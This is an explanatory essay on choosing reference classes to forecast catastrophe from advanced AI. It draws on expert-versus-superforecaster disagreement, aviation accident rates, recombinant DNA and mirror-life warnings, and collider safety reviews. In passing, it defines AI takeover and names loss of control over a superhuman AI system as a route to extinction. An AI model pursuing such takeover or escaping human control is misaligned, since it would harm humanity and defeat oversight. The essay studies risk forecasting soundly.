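# Choosing reference classes for forecasting catastrophe from advanced AI

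## What is a reference class, and why does the choice matter for AI?

Reference class forecasting predicts how a new case will turn out from how similar cases turned out. It has become a point of dispute in the debate over advanced AI, where informed people differ enormously about the danger. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people, in two groups, how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (roughly, human extinction or a collapse without recovery). The median estimate was 20% in the concerned group, made up of AI safety researchers and others who knew the field, and 0.12% in the sceptical group. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists who earned that name through an accurate record on questions that resolve within months or a few years.

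Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that sceptics and people concerned about AI risk often disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, once humans arrived. Each starting point is a choice of past cases, and neither comes from studying AI itself.

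### The outside view and where it came from

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar to the case in question and uses to estimate the probability of an outcome. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If 3 of 200 comparable dams failed, the base rate of failure is 1.5%.

The method goes back to work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on why plans go wrong. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes information about the single case from information about the distribution of outcomes in similar cases. For a publisher forecasting sales of a new novel, the first kind includes its author, style and plot, and the second is how well novels in general sell. People rely heavily on the first kind, even when it is thin and unreliable, and neglect the second. Forecasting from the details and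 causal workings of the case is now known as the inside view, and forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases as the outside view.

People tend to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have overrun many times before. Kahneman and Tversky called this the "planning fallacy" and explained it partly by arithmetic. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent mishaps at 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Planners tend to miss this when they go through the plan piece by piece, but they can account for it without listing the mishaps by asking how long such buildings usually take.

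In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells the story of a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a curriculum for a new school subject in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the job would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman recalled in McKinsey Quarterly that he then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. About 40% of them had given up, and the expert could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The expert also rated the present team slightly below average. The expert already knew about the other teams when writing down an estimate much like everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and hardly anyone used the result.

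Flyvbjerg, who turned the idea into a working procedure for transport projects, sets out three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class from credible data.
3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Kahneman and Tversky's original version had five steps, because it also told the forecaster what to do with the inside view. The expert makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well estimates of that kind predict outcomes, and then moves the estimate towards the class average:

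corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 when the predictions are worthless and 1 when they are perfect. In their example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The expert would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, so *r* is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

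The formula is for quantities such as sales, but the same reasoning applies to probabilities, and it explains why the choice of class matters so much for AI. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes from the details of AI systems, so nobody can show that *r* is far above zero. The closer *r* is to zero, the closer the forecast should stay to the class average. Forecasters who pick different classes therefore get different answers, and adjusting for the inside view does little to narrow the gap.

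Many forecasters use a base rate as their prior, the probability they assign before considering the evidence at hand. But Kahneman and Tversky point out that the two are distinct. A base rate is a kind of data, while a prior is whatever probability a forecaster starts with, which can rest on a theory or a hunch.

### How far the method reaches

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that they had not systematically tested their procedure, and that some problems, such as forecasting when someone would find a cure for leukaemia, are nearly unique. They wrote that directly relevant data are always missing in long-term forecasting, and suggested using data from related cases instead. To predict England's share of a future market in personal urban transport, for example, a forecaster could start from its share of the market across many advanced technologies and adjust from there. People who compare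 AI with earlier technologies, or with the arrival of humans on a new continent, are also using related cases, but ones much less similar to what they are forecasting.

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Both concessions apply to AI. But *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes a strong tendency among forecasters to treat each problem as unique, and Kahneman and Tversky had already argued that knowing a case well strengthens this tendency. AI researchers would therefore probably feel that AI is an exception whether or not it is one. Their feeling is weak evidence that AI is an exception, though the features of AI that prompt it may be better evidence.

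Kahneman and Tversky anticipated the objection that forecasts near the class average will almost never predict anything extraordinary. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few extraordinary outcomes only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones. That trade-off is a bad one for forecasts of book sales. Many false alarms might be acceptable when the outcome is human extinction, but that is a reason to take precautions and doesn't change the probability of extinction.

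### One flight, several accident rates

Suppose a traveller wants to know the accident risk of a flight with an African airline that belongs to IATA, the airlines' trade association. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights worldwide during 2025, or 1.32 per million. It also reported rates of 0.72 per million for its member airlines, 3.09 for non-members and 7.86 for African carriers. The traveller's flight belongs to the class of all flights, the class of flights by member airlines and the class of flights by African carriers. The estimated risk is about eleven times higher using the African rate than using the member rate.

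Using the aircraft's model as the reference class gives yet another estimate. Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type*, a chart of Boeing's data up to 2024, shows several common models that had never had a fatal crash in which the aircraft was a total loss. The Boeing 787 was one of them until Air India 171 crashed in 2025 and killed 241 people on board. A traveller who had relied on the model's record would have put the risk at zero. A record without disasters puts an upper limit on how large the risk can plausibly be, but that limit is high when the record is short.

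Narrowing the class can improve the fit, but it leaves fewer accidents from which to estimate a rate. The African rate is based on only seven accidents in 2025 and was 12.13 the year before, so much of the change may be chance. A class limited to flights with the same airline, model, route and season as this one would fit better but contain almost no accidents. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem and have proposed several rules for solving it. Aviation is an easier case than AI because there are tens of millions of flights a year and people mostly agree on what counts as an accident. For AI, people disagree about which past cases to include and which outcome to count.

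### Dangerous technologies and mistaken warnings

People who argue about AI often confuse how often technologies cause catastrophes with how often warnings of catastrophe come true. Both kinds of reasoning appear in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. One participant, summing up the sceptics' case, placed the arguments for AI risk in a class of long, abstract arguments that are "often wrong". A sceptic pointed to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. These are claims about the record of warnings. The comparison with large mammals is a claim about events, so its strength doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever issued a warning.

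The two rates can differ widely. Suppose critics seriously warned about 20 of 1,000 major technologies, and 2 of the 1,000 caused a catastrophe. The base rate per technology is 0.2%. The base rate per warning is 10% if critics had warned about both of those technologies, and zero if they had warned about neither.

AI belongs to both classes because it is a technology and many people have warned about it. If warnings carry any information, the rate of catastrophe for technologies in general is too low for a technology that has attracted warnings. A poor record of past warnings is a reason to discount the next one, but it isn't evidence that technology is safe, because harm may come from a source nobody anticipated.

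### Extinction, catastrophe and takeover

A base rate is always the rate of a particular outcome. Extinction means no humans survive. Catastrophe is a broader term for global harm that can refer to extinction, mass death or loss of human control, so it needs to be defined wherever it appears. A takeover means AI systems gain control of most of the resources humans now control, whether or not humans survive.

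The 22-person study defined "existential catastrophe" more strictly than the phrase suggests, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million. A war that killed billions but left the survivors to rebuild would not count, nor would a takeover that left humans numerous and comfortable. The choice of outcome changed the forecasts. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%. The sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe.

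A class that suits one of these outcomes can mislead about another. Wars and pandemics supply a base rate for mass death, but none has ended the species. The mammals that died out after humans arrived are relevant to extinction, while chimpanzees are relevant to takeover because they survive in a world that humans control. The choice of class also depends on the route to disaster. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, lists three routes from AI to global catastrophe: military use, faster progress in other hazardous sciences, and loss of control over an AI system with superhuman abilities. It links the last most directly to extinction. The history of arms races can inform an estimate for military use, but it is much less relevant to whether people can control a system more capable than they are.

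### What can become of a warning

Sorting past warnings of disaster requires four categories, because a disaster can fail to happen for very different reasons. Sceptics who cite these warnings usually sort them into only two groups, those that came true and those that did not.

| Fate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Later evidence shows that the hazard did not exist or was far smaller than people feared | Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere; calculations, and then the 1945 test, showed otherwise |
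| Prevented harm | The hazard was real but did not strike, because people acted on the warning | Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer; governments phased them out, and the layer escaped far worse damage |
| Untested warning | Nobody built the technology, so events neither confirmed nor refuted the warning | Eric Drexler warned in 1986 that self-copying nanomachines could overrun the living world; no such machines exist |
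| Borne out | The harm arrived | Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria; resistant infections now kill about a million people a year |

How a forecaster treats prevented harms and untested warnings can change the base rate several times over. In a hypothetical set of ten warnings, four were false alarms, three described harms that were prevented, two were never tested, and one came true. Only 10% of the warnings ended in the harm they described, but of the eight that were tested, 50% concerned a real hazard. The 10% figure suits a forecaster who expects people to respond to AI about as well as they responded to earlier dangers. The 50% figure measures how often the hazard was real, whether or not people prevented the harm.

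Real warnings are harder to classify than invented ones because a false alarm and a prevented harm both end without a disaster. Distinguishing them requires evidence about the hazard itself.

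## What became of the warnings about recombinant DNA?

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of its developers warned that it might create new diseases, but no such disease has appeared. The warning was a false alarm for most of the experiments, but it is harder to classify for the few that looked most dangerous, because biologists held off on doing them.

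### Berg's experiment and the 1974 moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals. Berg's laboratory planned to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Janet Mertz, a student in the laboratory, began working towards this in December 1970. The following June, Mertz attended Robert Pollack's summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object.

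The fear was that the altered bacteria would escape the lab in somebody's gut, multiply, and carry tumour genes from person to person. Nobody knew whether SV40 caused cancer in people, although millions had received it by accident in polio vaccines between 1955 and 1962. Berg's group joined the DNA in the test tube but never put it into bacteria.

Other researchers soon made the technique much easier, and a 1973 conference of biologists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which published an open letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in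 *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists resented the request but all of them observed it.

There was no agreed numerical estimate of the risk. Berg and Singer remembered some scientists and officials who were certain that the research was inviting disaster, and others who thought it posed no risk. In a 2015 remark quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Berg said the committee's members believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that none of them could say the risk was zero. They warned publicly that they could not rule out harm, which is a much weaker claim than predicting it.

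The public debate went well beyond that claim. In the essay *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, Rogers (2023), a journalist who covered the controversy, recalls street protests and a mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who warned of "monsters". Anyone who scores the warning has to decide whether to score the committee's claim or the mayor's.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium. They had little data. Over loud opposition from some eminent participants, they agreed that most of the research should go ahead under strict precautions, but that experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxin genes should not be done.

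The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot 1983) describes how they worked. Each type of experiment required a level of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. It also required a level of biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would do badly outside the laboratory. The basic level used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For the higher levels, biologists weakened K-12 further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. The guidelines still prohibited some experiments.

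The rules applied to institutions that took federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of them meant to cover private companies as well, but none reached the floor of either house. Some cities and states passed their own rules. Cambridge stopped the higher-containment work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents with no prior knowledge of the subject heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra restrictions.

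### What changed minds

For Berg's fear to come true, the bacteria had to escape, survive in a person or in the environment, keep the foreign DNA or pass it to hardier bacteria, and then do harm with it. Biologists could test some of these steps separately without waiting for an epidemic.

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on the E. coli strain K-12. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. K-12 had spent decades in laboratories and no longer colonised a normal gut, and a bacterium needs many genes working together to cause disease. Other studies found that unaltered bacteria usually outcompeted those carrying foreign DNA unless the environment favoured the altered ones. Growing evidence that species exchange DNA in nature also made the laboratory combinations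 look less novel.

Berg had changed his position by that October and was arguing against legislation. Scientists who wanted to continue their research had an interest in finding it safe, so the tests deserve more weight than the shift in opinion.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH ran the test closest to Berg's original fear. Their team inserted the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 bacteria. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection, then checked the animals' blood for antibodies to the virus. Mice catch polyoma very easily, so even a little working virus should have shown up. The mice that received live bacteria carrying the viral DNA on a plasmid did not become infected.

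In another part of the work, the team used a virus that infects bacteria to carry two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end. Injecting this material did infect some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself. Defenders of the research concluded that putting a tumour virus into bacteria made it less dangerous. Critics, including one on NIH's advisory committee, concluded that bacteria could give a virus a new route into animals. The defenders had the stronger argument about the risk of an epidemic, since the natural virus was already spreading more efficiently than anything the team had made. But the experiments covered only one virus and a weak host, so they could not establish the risk of every combination.

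The survival tests also gave mixed results. Stuart Levy found that crippled strains lasted longer in human volunteers than their designers had predicted, and other studies found *E. coli* surviving unexpectedly well in sewage plants and on laboratory benches. These results weakened the case that engineered bacteria could not escape, but they were much weaker evidence that escaped bacteria would make anyone ill.

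In December 1978, before the polyoma results appeared, NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. It then revised the guidelines about every three months and exempted many more experiments. Berg and Singer reported in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, that most of the work was no longer regulated, and that good high schools taught it.

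### False alarm or prevented harm?

The best evidence that the alarm was false is that nobody found a case of actual harm after the containment rules were relaxed. If containment had been preventing epidemics, some should have broken out once laboratories stopped using it. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, many under rules much looser than those of 1976 and some in companies that federal law did not require to follow any rules.

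The number of experiments alone would not show that the research was safe. If three in every million caused an outbreak, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first million. The experiments were also not a random sample, since biologists did most of them in E. coli K-12 and NIH exempted the safest types first. The count is reassuring only when combined with an understanding of why K-12 is harmless, and only for the kinds of experiments that understanding covers.

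It does not extend to putting genes for virulence or drug resistance into organisms that already cause disease. In 2001 Australian researchers added a single mouse gene to mousepox virus, hoping to make a contraceptive for pest control, and produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but the result showed that adding a gene can make a pathogen considerably deadlier. The guidelines (NIH, 2024) still require the NIH director's approval for some experiments.

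The warning is therefore best split in two. The fear that ordinary gene-splicing in laboratory *E. coli* would start epidemics was a false alarm. The fear about the most dangerous combinations concerned a real hazard, and precautions may have prevented some harm, though nobody can say how much. AI Impacts quotes Berg as saying in 2007 that the scientists had "overestimated the risks", but that it was sensible to be prudent because they had no data to go on. A precaution can be reasonable when people take it even if it later turns out to have been unnecessary.

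Three kinds of evidence could separate the two readings more sharply:

- Deliberate attempts to produce the feared harm in susceptible animals, as Rowe and Martin made.
- Records of accidents. Escapes that did no harm would point to a false alarm, while escapes of harmful organisms that a barrier stopped would point to prevented harm.
- Comparisons between laboratories that did the same work under strict and loose rules.

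For K-12 there is a good deal of the first kind and, because of the relaxation, something close to the third. There is much less of either for the experiments that NIH prohibited, because the prohibition also stopped people from learning what would have happened.

A sceptic about AI can fairly put the K-12 half among the false alarms, but it is a weak test of the warners' judgement. If Berg's committee had privately put the chance of disaster at 1%, its members would have expected a harmless outcome, and that outcome would hardly count against them. It would count more against anyone who had been certain of disaster in 1975. It also tells us little about how well calibrated scientists are when they put a danger at 20%, as the typical member of the concerned group did for AI.

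### Fifty years later: mirror bacteria

Biologists returned to Asilomar for the anniversary in February 2025 to discuss the hazards of current biotechnology, and that September NIH announced that it would overhaul its guidelines. The draft replacement in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) cuts paperwork for low-risk research but extends oversight to all hazardous biological agents, including unmodified pathogens. This wider scope fits the lesson of the K-12 work, that the danger depends much more on the organism than on the technique.

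By then biologists had issued a new warning, this time about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues (2024) argued that nobody should make one.

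Their argument starts with immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Bacteria regularly leak through the skin, gut and lungs of healthy animals, and immune defences usually clear them. Mirror bacteria might escape those defences and keep multiplying. Experiments already show that mirror proteins resist being cut up, which normally has to happen before the body makes antibodies. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria would not necessarily starve either, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness.

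Adamala and colleagues gave no probability either. They wrote that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and that most of them had begun as sceptics. Their warning was close to that of Berg's committee. But while the Asilomar conference let work resume behind barriers, the 2024 group opposed making even crippled mirror bacteria, because laboratories have accidents and anyone with a crippled strain could remove its safeguards fairly easily. They asked funders to refuse such projects, and recommended preventing anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

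Some of the signatories were giving up their own plans to build mirror cells. Two of them recalled in Think Global Health that members of the group had spent years working towards the technology. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million for building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Kate Adamala, the paper's first author, later said that virtually everyone who had wanted to make such cells had agreed not to (relayed in Slashdot, *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, September 2025). Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported that no group was known to be trying to make them.

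Stopping work on mirror bacteria meant giving up comparatively little. Estimates put a working mirror bacterium 10 to 30 years away, and the World Health Organization sees little use for one. Its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that chemists could make the useful mirror molecules without it. Recombinant DNA was expected to bring insulin, vaccines and a new way of doing biology, so the pressure to resume that research was far greater. This difference matters when using either episode as a precedent for pausing AI development.

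Official bodies have largely backed the warning about mirror life. WHO accepts that it could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board rates the risk as low for mirror molecules but extraordinarily high for self-replicating mirror life, according to United Nations University's summary of the board's brief. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges the United States to start early on laws and treaties, which take years.

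Specialists are less united than this suggests. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop at which participants disagreed about whether mirror cells could survive in the wild, and one said that significant evidence needed to judge the threat was missing. They also disagreed about where research should stop. Some would stop at a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, while others thought large technical hurdles might remain even after that.

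Researchers can test parts of the hazard without making a mirror organism. They can expose immune cells or animals to mirror molecules, much as Rowe and Martin tested a tumour virus in a weakened host. If these tests showed that immune systems cope well, the warning would start to look like a false alarm. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a method of detecting mirror life by the way its molecules twist light, and researchers could try that method first on ordinary cells. But they cannot learn from molecules how a whole mirror bacterium would fare in soil or in a living animal, and that part of the warning will stay untested as long as biologists keep to their agreement.

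## What became of the warnings about particle colliders?

The biologists at Asilomar had little data and gave no probability of disaster. Physicists have also asked whether an experiment could destroy the world, and they knew enough theory to attempt a calculation. They first attempted one during the Second World War, when some designers of the atomic bomb worried that its heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing more heat and starting a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere.

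*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes the Los Alamos report on the question. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction, but conceded a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way. They recommended further work and didn't estimate the risk.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders. In Buck's account, which AI Impacts quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations gave slightly less. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division, replied in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". In 2000 Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that the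 figure was "far, far too large" and that Compton had made it up. Compton never publicly disputed Buck's account, so the threshold may have been genuine, but Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced the estimate.

### Three ways to destroy the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A letter writer in Scientific American asked whether it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned another speculative possibility, lumps of matter called strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his reply set off a surge of media inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), and the laboratory's director asked four physicists,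 including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. Some theorists have suggested that matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A strangelet is a small lump of this hypothetical matter. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would collect electrons and behave like an odd atom. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb nearby nuclei, growing perhaps until it had turned the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

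*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the committee's revised report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, set out four conditions for this to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to produce a lump of it. The committee thought each condition unlikely, especially the last. Strangelets would be cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so physicists compared making a strangelet this way to making an ice cube in a furnace. A deliberately generous model gave a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that RHIC would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet.

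The committee quickly dismissed the risk of creating a black hole. Even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the effect, gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10⁻²² times the strength needed to form one.

The remaining fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of lower-energy space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

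### What the Moon's survival shows

Theory can be wrong, so physicists also looked for places where nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays are particles, including heavy nuclei, that travel through space at enormous speeds. They strike the Moon's surface directly because the Moon has no atmosphere. The committee's preferred calculation for strangelets went as follows:

1. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays hit iron in the lunar soil about 60 billion times a second, at energies at least as high as those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. That makes about 10²⁸ collisions in the Moon's lifetime.
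2. Most strangelets would break up in the soil before they came to rest. Dividing by a million to allow for this leaves the equivalent of 10²² collisions.
3. The Moon still exists, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet in any one collision is probably no more than about 1 in 10²².
4. Physicists expected RHIC to make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years. Multiplying the two figures gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion, for the collider's whole life.

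But RHIC would collide gold nuclei, which are much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and would do so at higher energies than the older machine. The bound therefore depends on which natural collisions count as similar enough to RHIC's.

| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Upper bound on the chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 50 billion |
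| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | No limit |

The reference class problem recurs here. As with the flight, the closest match gives the weakest conclusion. The committee took the first row most seriously because theory suggested that strangelets would form more readily at lower energies and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. So the committee relied on theory to choose the class even for this apparently empirical bound.

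The Moon also differs from a collider in how fast a strangelet would be moving. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the debris keeps moving forward at high speed. If strangelets emerged only at the average speed of the colliding nuclei, none would survive in lunar soil, and the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC is safe.

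*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other. Some of these collisions are nearly head-on, and any slow strangelets they produced would drift in space until new stars swept them up. The strangelets would then consume the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. A typical galaxy has only about five supernovae per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised this rate by half. This assumption limited the chance of producing a slow strangelet to 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 50 million) over ten years of running RHIC.

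Their argument doesn't cover a strangelet that survived for more than a ten-millionth of a second but decayed long before a star formed. Such a strangelet could be dangerous at RHIC and leave no trace in the stars. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that sufficiently pessimistic assumptions could invalidate all the limits based purely on observation. They considered those assumptions contrived, and pointed out that invalidating a limit doesn't make a disaster more likely.

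The bounds on vacuum decay are much stronger, because a bubble that started far away long ago could have reached us by now. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have happened close enough for a bubble to have reached us. The resulting bound is 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for iron and 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for gold, although nobody would have survived to observe a bubble that did reach us.

### Is one in 50 million small enough?

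Kent objected that these bounds were too weak for the stakes. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. The committee's weakest usable bound, 1 in 100,000, amounts to 60,000. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad.

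Kent took his standard for comparison from British policy on radioactive waste, which limited the chance of accidents that might kill about five people to one in a million a year. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from an accident that would kill everyone gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and Kent's rough allowance for future generations lowers it to 10⁻²². Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had discussed a looser test that would accept any risk smaller than that of extinction by asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that one danger doesn't justify adding another that people could easily avoid.

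The 120 deaths come from an upper bound on the risk and are not a forecast. As Kent stressed, the bounds show how large the risk could be without contradicting the observations, and the true risk could be zero. The bounds are also less firm than they look, because the Moon figures use the chance per collision at which one dangerous strangelet would be expected in the Moon's history. At that rate the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. A bound with 95% confidence would allow a risk about three times as large.

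The physicists' first descriptions of their results were too reassuring. According to Kent, the committee's original report called a bound of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the committee dropped such remarks and made clear that its case rested mainly on theory. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at their upper bound on the risk, the expected number of disasters over that period is one. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposed an experiment, with the participation of experts who had no stake in it. The physicists had a strong theoretical case, but Kent was right that the observational bounds could not establish safety on their own.

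### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would reach much higher energies. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller there, and had recommended improving the argument. Shortly before the LHC started, CERN commissioned a new review from five physicists, four of them on its own staff.

In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) first considered proton collisions, the LHC's main work. Its two largest detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ collisions. Cosmic rays with at least as much effective energy had already struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. Including cosmic rays that had struck all the stars in the visible universe raised the total to about 10³¹ programmes.

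The argument that black holes posed no danger was longer. In standard theory, gravity is far too weak for the LHC to make them, but some theories with extra dimensions of space allowed microscopic ones. Physicists expected these to vanish almost immediately by giving off Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, however, and some physicists had suggested using colliders to test for it, so critics asked why anyone should risk the planet on the assumption that it exists.

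The 2008 review therefore considered what would happen if the black holes were stable. Electrically charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, where billions would have accumulated with no visible effect. Neutral ones could have passed straight through. If space-time had seven or more dimensions, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the planet would survive for billions of years. If it had only five or six, growth could be faster, but then cosmic rays would also have produced black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars. Those stars are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes and would have been destroyed long ago, but astronomers still observe them.

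For strangelets, the review used RHIC's results. The particles from its collisions closely matched the furnace model, which predicted that the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets.

Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat, and they gave no probability of disaster. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, did mention probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

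### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Nobody can be that confident of not having made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

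where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and disaster would have a one in a thousand chance if it were flawed. The total is

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so replacing the report's 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ would lower the total by only about 0.1%. The correction matters mainly for tiny probabilities. It would hardly change a reported risk of 10%.

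Forecasters can estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, P(not A), from a reference class of scientific arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. The supernova argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

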